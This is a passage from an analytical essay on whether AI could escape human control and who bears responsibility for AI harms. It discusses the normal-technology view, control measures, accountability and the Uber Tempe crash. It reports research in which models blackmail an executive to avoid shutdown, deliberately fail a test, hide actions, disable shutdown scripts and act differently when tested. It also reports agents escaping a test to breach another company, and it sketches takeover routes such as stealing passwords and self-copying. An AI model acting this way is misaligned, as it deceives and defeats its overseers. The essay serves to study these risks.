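A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is continuous with past technologies. A more damaging point comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They were writing about human attackers, but an AI agent that broke into a company's servers would not need to wait for the company to redesign its workflows either. Slow adoption is therefore a much better answer to the argument that people could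 lose control gradually than to the takeover argument.

### Limits that thinking doesn't remove

In 2008 the writer Kevin Kelly coined the word *thinkism* for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems such as disease by thought alone. He argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body functions just by reading existing research. Someone has to do experiments, and cells and patients take time to respond.

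Narayanan and Kapoor apply this point to AI. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars learned through a similar cycle of practice, but it took over two decades because crashes kill people and developers could expand their trials only cautiously. Organizations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and societies restrict experiments on people and economies. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *The AI Trilemma*, similarly argued that national power takes more than having the best model on a laboratory server, because armed forces, governments and companies all face friction when they put a model to use.

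Critics argue that an AI system could take control without overcoming these limits. A system that had to invent a new weapon would probably need a laboratory and a lot of time. But one that stole passwords, copied itself and hired people online could do much of its practice on computers, where a failed attempt may have no consequences and the system can try again within seconds. It could also wait, if people found it useful enough to keep it running. Physical limits make some routes to a takeover slow and easy to notice, but they matter least for the kind of work AI agents already do.

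### Control by many ordinary measures

People often imagine control of AI as either giving a system perfect values or having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is adequate. A person who has to approve every decision soon becomes a rubber stamp, or the employer loses business to a competitor that doesn't bother. They favor a range of measures between these extremes, many of them borrowed from other kinds of engineering:

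- **Audits and monitoring.** People test a system before and during its use, and step in when its behavior departs from what they expect.
- **Least privilege.** A system can reach only the data and tools its task requires.
- **Fail-safes and circuit breakers.** A malfunctioning system falls back to a safe state, and it stops automatically when some measurement crosses a limit.
- **Reversible actions.** Designers let people undo changes the system makes.
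- **Layered supervision.** Simpler, more reliable AI systems check the work of more capable ones and refer doubtful cases to people.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They think market forces will drive most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. For example, the self-driving company Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its license and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. But they admit that market pressure did much less to make social media safe, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm.

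In the imaginary benefits office, a circuit breaker could halt automatic decisions if refusals rose by a fifth in a week. It would work well in year 3, when 120 caseworkers could take over. By year 6 only 15 would be left, and the director might justify switching the AI back on the same day. People who fear a gradual loss of control could accept every measure on the list and still doubt that organizations would keep enough staff to use them.

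Those who fear a takeover doubt that the safeguards would fail independently. Suppose an agent must get past four safeguards to do serious harm, and each stops it nine times out of ten. If the failures are independent, the agent gets past all four once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent skilled enough to beat one safeguard may well beat the others too. If, after beating the first, it gets past each of the other three half the time, it succeeds once in 80 attempts, or 125 times as often. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders have capable AI too, and can inspect a system's internal workings. That would help less if the defenders' tools shared the weaknesses of the system they were checking.

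### LeCun on the desire to dominate

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that machines wouldn't want power just because they were intelligent. Humans want to dominate, in this view, because their ancestors evolved in competitive social groups, and nobody has to build that desire into a machine. LeCun's favorite counterexample is the orangutan, which is intelligent but mostly solitary and has little interest in dominating other orangutans.

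Bostrom could agree with all of this, since instrumental convergence doesn't require any wish to dominate. Russell made this point with the example of a coffee-fetching robot in a 2019 online debate with LeCun. LeCun replied that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards. He argued that if they noticed a problem, they could add terms to the objective, much as legislators amend a law.

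LeCun proposed a design like this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The machine would use a model of the world to predict the results of each possible plan, then choose the plan with the lowest predicted penalty. Its designers would fix some of the penalties permanently. For example, they could give a kitchen robot a huge penalty for any plan that moved a knife close to a person, so it would choose another way to slice carrots.

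LeCun's proposal assumes that designers can write penalties that cover situations they haven't thought of, which critics deny. The robot must also correctly predict that a plan will endanger someone, or the penalty won't affect its choice. And developers of today's leading models mostly don't specify objectives this way. LeCun's description of a safer machine that somebody might build is useful, but it gives little assurance about the machines companies are building now.

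LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. This is reasonable for faults that show up in testing. But unlike jet engines, some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so testing can miss some of their faults.

### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That number reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the question. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different, because no observation made now can reveal what future leaders will do.

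Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk partly because of how organizations adopt technology. In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world to get raw materials. They argue that nobody would give such a system control of anything important before it had done well in smaller jobs. If it were sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and robbed the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

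The obvious reply is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a deceptive system behaves well until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem. They note that researchers already test for it, and they expect AI to help detect it as well as make it possible. Their critics doubt that examiners will keep detecting deception by a system that is better than they are at the relevant work.

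The asteroid comparison also supports precautions more than Narayanan and Kapoor might like. If the estimate had stayed at 2%, governments would have had good reason to plan a deflection mission before anyone knew whether the asteroid would hit. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. They reject calculations based on estimates such as Carlsmith's because the probabilities can't be derived from similar past events or a precise model. This criticism is fair, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

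### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor building resilience over nonproliferation. *Resilience* is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *Nonproliferation* means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation would be difficult to enforce and dangerous to rely on. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If a country relied on keeping a dangerous capability scarce and failed, it would face the danger all at once, with poor defenses. Restrictions would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so a single flaw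 could spread widely, as worms did among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Developers also can't build every defense into the model. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model often can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect the recipient either way. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders whether or not a suspicious customer used AI. Many of these measures would help against a misaligned system too. A hospital that has patched its software is harder for both criminals and escaped AI agents to break into.

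Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the process would be painless. When worms and viruses first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders eventually caught up by improving software, rewarding people who reported flaws, and using automated tools that found vulnerabilities faster than any human could, although attackers had access to the same tools.

Thompson thinks AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, which may justify extraordinary government action. A more basic problem is that resilience helps a society recover from a shock, but no society can recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Resilience can prevent those outcomes only if the defenses stop a dangerous system before it becomes too powerful, so the argument again depends on people being able to limit an AI system's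 power.

Some measures for resilience could make AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor support open-weight models because they spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but they acknowledge that such models might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend caution and a readiness to change course. They are more confident about measures that would help in either case, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, partly reconciles these concerns. Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time before a new capability spreads, when people know what is coming and can prepare. A few months' delay is much more useful if someone spends it repairing hospital software.

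Governments mostly haven't done the work of building resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the failure to slow legislatures and poor coordination among agencies, and concede that restrictions on AI companies appeal to governments partly because they are easier to impose. Governments may therefore fail to build resilience even if it is the better policy.

### What 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated internal test and compromised Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explained how this and similar incidents had changed their thinking.

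They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, because they expected the risks to come mainly from widespread use. And they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. In 2025 they thought AI often gave defenders the advantage in that field, but by September 2026 they found it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they wanted urgent action.

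Their mistake about companies is the most serious for their argument. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI could have kept control by fairly ordinary means, as they had argued people could, but it didn't. Their case now depends less on what companies will do by default and more on what laws and better-run organizations could make them do.

They have also become less confident about the engineering. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't "even seem particularly hard". A year later they wrote that controlling AI agents was not a solved problem and would keep up with advancing capabilities only with enough investment. They remained "cautiously optimistic", and still thought that additional money would do more good in control than in alignment.

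Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents also supported their expectation that warning signs would appear while the harm was still small. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is encouraging, but people know only about the agents they caught, so they can't conclude that every agent is bad at hiding.

The largest uncertainty is recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it, arguing that AI couldn't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They admitted in a footnote to the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described their framework as correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied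 that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But a discontinuity is a big exception, since many people who fear a takeover expect one of that kind.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit laboratory to study AI's progress and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They believe AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. They also wrote that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI's risks and "must become central".

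### Politics, pedigree and blame

Evidence could show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, and some already has. Politicians can dismiss the same danger for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". This is a reason to hurry if AI will obey whoever builds it, but it doesn't support that assumption.

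The history of the idea also doesn't settle whether AI could overpower humans. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes debate about AI. Decades before the 1990s, Turing and Good described machines surpassing humans and possibly controlling them, and the prediction could be correct even if a novelist had made it first.

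Other writers object to talk of runaway AI because it can help companies avoid blame. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on a model's behavior and neglect management's decisions may end up building the company's defense. They could be right even if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes, since a company that knowingly builds something it can't control bears more responsibility. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, but add that recognizing a company's responsibility isn't enough to prevent the next incident.

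## The view that responsibility lies with the people who build and use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether people can keep control of AI. Other researchers are more concerned with who is responsible for what it does, and much of what they say would hold whether control proved easy or hard. They regard an AI system as an artefact, a thing people make for a purpose. They argue that it can cause harm but can't deserve blame, so the people who build, sell and use it are responsible.

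### Artefacts and choices

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave a blunt version of this view in a 2010 essay, *Robots Should Be Slaves*. The essay is mostly about ownership. It argues that people own robots and determine their goals and behavior, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. Bryson concluded that nobody should describe a robot as a person or give it moral or legal responsibility. That year Bryson also helped write principles for British robotics researchers, which held that humans are the responsible agents and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

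In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in law. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that companies could use such persons to shield themselves from liability. If the robot is legally liable but has no money, the victim gets no compensation and the manufacturer keeps its profits.

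Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, calls for accountability, responsibility and transparency in her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She wants developers to be able to explain and justify what a system does, people to know their own part in its decisions, and outsiders to be able to inspect how it works. She uses "responsible AI" to describe how people behave, and doesn't assign any of the responsibility to machines.

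Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants. People at the company chose its goal, perhaps to predict which applicants would stay longest, and chose to train it on data from twenty years of hiring mostly men. They also gave it permission to send rejection emails, and released it before anyone had tested it on applicants over 50. If the system then rejects a well-qualified woman of 55, saying that the algorithm turned her down is true but leaves out those four human decisions.

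Holding people responsible for AI does not make AI harmless. A wildfire has no moral responsibility, yet firefighters often lose control of one. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that AI has no moral agency and still expect it to kill everyone. To conclude that AI won't overpower people, one also has to show that people's choices shape its behavior closely enough to prevent the harm.

### The reply to the pause letter

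In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the signers. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that described language models as stitching words together from statistical patterns without any grasp of meaning. Four of the people who wrote that paper objected to the letter.

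Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted attention on the harm companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

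They also denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to make the companies that build and deploy AI tools responsible for their safety. They wanted artists, gig workers, content moderators and migrants under automated surveillance to have a say. They did not ask for a halt. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

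Their complaint is partly about blame and partly about attention. On blame, others have since made the same point about "rogue" agents, and Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) direct it at the UN panel's account of the Hugging Face breach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Companies do have an interest in vague talk about what "the AI" did, but describing a system's behavior need not excuse anyone. Someone who says "the dog bit the postman because its owner left the gate open" is describing what the dog did and blaming the owner, and anyone who has to prevent another bite needs to know about both.

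Researchers can test the part about attention because it is a claim about people's psychology. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't cover how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, and one concern could still displace the other in those decisions.

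### The responsibility gap

Blame normally requires knowledge and control, and the people who make a learning machine may have too little of either. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) first explains how people assign responsibility for simpler things. You are at fault if you burn down your house with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Operating instructions, written or understood, transfer control from the maker to the user by letting the user know what to expect.

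A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The system also learns by trial and error, so its mistakes are part of how it works, not simply defects that a better programmer would have removed.

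Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a much worse case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Together the two philosophers' reasoning comes to this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do, because its behavior depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves them.
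3. Its users often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
5. So a learning machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

Step 4 relies mainly on Sparrow, who argues that holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and that punishment has to make its target suffer in a way other people would take seriously. Damaging a robot or docking its wages wouldn't count unless the robot could suffer in that way. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do.

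Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, and so must change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow thinks armies should not deploy such weapons, because killing people without anyone being answerable for their deaths treats them like vermin. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but Sparrow expects combat to eventually become too fast for that.

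The parameters of many of today's AI models don't change after release, so these models fit step 2 less neatly than the elevator does. The step still applies in substance, because users keep putting the models into situations that nobody tested.

### Answering for a risk

The best-known reply is that people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire near a village is responsible for shells that land in it, although nobody can choose exactly where each shell falls. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer this approach, but he finds it unfair when a weapon really selects its own targets, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the more the officer is blamed for decisions that someone or something else made.

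Sparrow's answer is weaker when the officer knows the odds. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon on 400 missions, knowing that it picks a wrong target in about one mission in 200. The officer should expect about two wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. The officer can fairly be asked to defend choosing a policy that was very likely to produce victims, even without having chosen who they would be.

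The same reasoning weakens a developer's excuse that nobody could have predicted what a model did. A manufacturer in 2004 might honestly have been surprised, but today's developers know that they can't fully predict what their models will do, and 28 governments acknowledged much the same in writing at Bletchley. A developer who releases a model knowing this has chosen to take a risk.

Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas without a specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms, and Matthias argues that nobody could fairly blame the programmer when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. That seems right, but people can be answerable for a decision without being guilty of anything. Whoever decided that the extra false alarms were acceptable should be able to explain why.

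People will still sometimes be hurt even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias notes that societies already live with such accidents and spread their costs through taxes and insurance. But Sparrow thinks they are intolerable in war if they happen routinely. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) answer that responsibility is not the crucial moral question even there. They ask whether autonomous weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and think some could.

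People can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a pilot whose aircraft steers itself away from collisions. Before relying on the aircraft, the pilot has a duty to check that its systems will let them do what a pilot ought to do. The pilot can't inspect every component, so engineers and mechanics share this duty, and the designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. If the system later leaves the pilot unable to prevent a disaster, investigators can look for the earlier duty that somebody neglected.

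### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where it became popular before people agreed on what it meant. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has little control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore draw on philosophical work on free will to propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

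The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The system must also behave suitably if the facts are different, so a correct result isn't enough. One image classifier seemed very good at distinguishing wolves from huskies, but it was responding to snow. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

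The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This person need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose, while still sober, to drink before driving.

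The two conditions allow a weapon to be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, if its users understand it well and confine it to situations it can handle. The standard concerns only whether humans are in charge, so a commander who is plainly guilty of deliberately using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may also have meaningful human control.

A system can also fall outside meaningful human control even if nobody involved is completely ignorant or means any harm. For example, a weapon's programmers may know exactly where it fails but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders may accept that responsibility but have little training and overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition then fails because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

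For weapons and cars, engineers can make tracking easier by simplifying the surroundings. For example, self-driving cars that are bad at avoiding cyclists could have their own lanes. General-purpose AI agents are harder to confine because people value them for handling tasks that nobody listed in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. That can be hard to verify, since the coin-seeking agent looked responsive until researchers moved the coin. They also leave open how responsive a system must be and whose reasons should count. A regulator would have to settle both questions before enforcing the standard.

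### The moral crumple zone

Insisting that humans are responsible doesn't ensure that the right humans get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which the nearest operator was blamed despite having only limited control over an automated system. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the human in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

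Elish's main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

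Aviation has a similar problem. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after its automation handed control to pilots who failed to recover from a stall. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the rules imply that only the pilot malfunctioned, although research had shown that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases.

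Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents. A handful of cases can't show how common crumple zones are, and Elish writes more about public perceptions of blame than about court judgments.

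### A death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was traveling at 45 miles per hour when its system detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and to rely on the safety driver instead.

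Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again with about one second to go. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

| | What investigators found | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Her phone distracted her throughout the trip; an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years of supervised probation |
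| Uber | Poor risk assessment; one safety driver per car instead of two; video of its drivers that it rarely checked; Volvo's own emergency braking switched off | No criminal charge; settlement with Herzberg's family |
| The driving software | Could not correctly identify a pedestrian crossing mid-block or predict her path | Uber changed it |
| Arizona | No safety review before companies tested on public roads | The NTSB recommended one |

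The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's failings, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs. By law, the agency identifies causes and does not assign blame.

Prosecutors had to do that. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighboring county. In a one-page letter in March 2019, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but didn't explain why. Polk also doubted that the video of the collision showed what the driver could have seen, and recommended an expert analysis. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment (Shepardson,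 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The television station KTNV reported that the offense could become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

Matthias's gap hardly appears in this case. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so somebody could have foreseen the danger and planned for it. But the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

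The software fails the tracking condition. The reason for not hitting a person is the same on and off a crosswalk, and the system didn't respond to it.

Tracing is more complicated because responsibility leads back to both Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez chose to stream a show, and responsibility leads back to that choice much as it does to a driver's choice to drink. Uber decided to remove the second safety driver, which made the remaining driver's job harder. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to make sure people are psychologically able to do the tasks assigned to them. Uber could check whether its drivers were watching the road but seldom did.

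Elish discussed the crash before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and noted that Tempe's police chief had quickly suggested Uber was probably not at fault. The idea of a moral crumple zone describes the punishment well, since the only person convicted of a crime had the least power over how Uber ran its tests. It describes Vasquez's conduct less well, because she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments were misleading, and according to the NTSB she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. Vasquez deserved some blame, but it is much harder to explain why a court never had to consider how much Uber deserved.

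### If nobody can repair the loss

After the crash that killed Herzberg, Uber made changes that could protect other pedestrians. It put a second person back in each test car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking available.

Holding people responsible after a disaster usually compensates victims, punishes wrongdoers, and makes other people more careful. These benefits depend on courts that can enforce their judgments and companies that still control their products. If people permanently lost control of AI, nobody could achieve any of this, even if they knew exactly which executive had approved the release.

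The threat of blame can still influence people beforehand, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would leave nobody able to assign blame. So if a permanent loss of control is possible, people who take human responsibility seriously have to do most of their work before a system exists. They might start with duties to test it and limit its access. If no precaution would make the risk acceptable, the same reasoning leads to a duty not to build the system. Unpredictability might excuse a developer after an accident, but a developer who recognizes it before training begins has a reason not to go ahead.

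The case for banning uncontrollable AI systems depends on the danger being real, and people who hold that builders are responsible disagree about whether it is. The members of the roundtable that wrote to Pope Leo XIV wanted both human responsibility and such a ban.

Sparrow accepts a duty not to deploy autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, not because the loss would be irreversible. Sparrow's argument concerns only war, but the principle would seem to apply even more strongly to a system that could leave nobody able to hold anyone to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more permissive. They think that current robots should not start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings, but that better technology, training and institutions might bring future weapons under meaningful human control.

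Timnit Gebru and colleagues rejected the premise in 2023, when they called powerful digital minds "imaginary". In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures, instead of attempting artificial general intelligence, a system meant to do almost anything. They argued that engineers can't properly test a machine that has no particular purpose. They came close to saying that people have a duty not to build such a system, but they did not accept that it would take over.

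Bryson has argued that people should not build machines to which they would owe moral duties. Dignum, Tucker and Ericson argue that liability for corporate misbehavior is already enough reason to act, and they prefer not to base the case for action on a disputed prediction of catastrophe.

Matthias dismisses giving up the technology as unrealistic, citing elevators, medical diagnosis, traffic control and the exploration of planets. The point is fair for these examples, since people would lose services they rely on or badly want. It is less persuasive for superintelligence, because nobody depends on a superintelligent machine yet. People who decided not to build one would give up only what they hoped to gain from it.

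## Whether AI systems already act against human intentions

A duty to take precautions before a disaster is easier to defend if AI systems already do things their developers tried to prevent. Researchers have staged many tests for such behavior. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's computers.

### Staged tests of blackmail, deception and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had not told the models to protect themselves, but had given them a goal that the company's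 plans threatened.

The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the models to avoid being shut down. They acknowledge that putting the affair and the shutdown in the same few emails may have hinted that the models were supposed to use the affair. One result is evidence against the idea that the models were merely acting out what they took to be a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This evidence is only as reliable as the model's statements about itself. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

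In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models take *covert actions*, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one scenario, a model about to take a chemistry test read in a document that a high score would prevent its release, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of runs and its o4-mini in 8.7%. The researchers then trained both models to reason from written rules against deception, and the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and models took fewer covert actions when they wrote this. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models believed they were being tested.

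The main study of shutdown resistance is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research. They gave 13 models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would switch off before they finished. A model could accept this or disable the shutdown program. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes disabled it even though they were instructed not to interfere. With the worst combination of model and instruction wording, this happened in 97% of trials.

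Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind told the models explicitly that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, 2025). When Palisade tried clearer wording, some models, including Grok 4, still interfered. A model that disables its off switch because it misread its instructions isn't trying to survive, but the person pressing the switch still can't use it to shut the model down.

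*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared this line of research to the attempts decades ago to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into striking anecdotes and often had no proper controls. The criticism is fair when someone relies on one transcript of a model plotting, but it is weaker against a count over thousands of runs with varied instructions. By July 2026 the UN's scientific panel had accepted the basic finding, stating that AI systems in laboratory settings had overridden their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, according to Rudaw.

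These experiments mostly test one model in isolation, so they provide little evidence about what many agents do once they can share information and copy one another. They also harm nobody, so they can't establish what agents do when a shortcut involves somebody else's property. In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI took a shortcut of that kind.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

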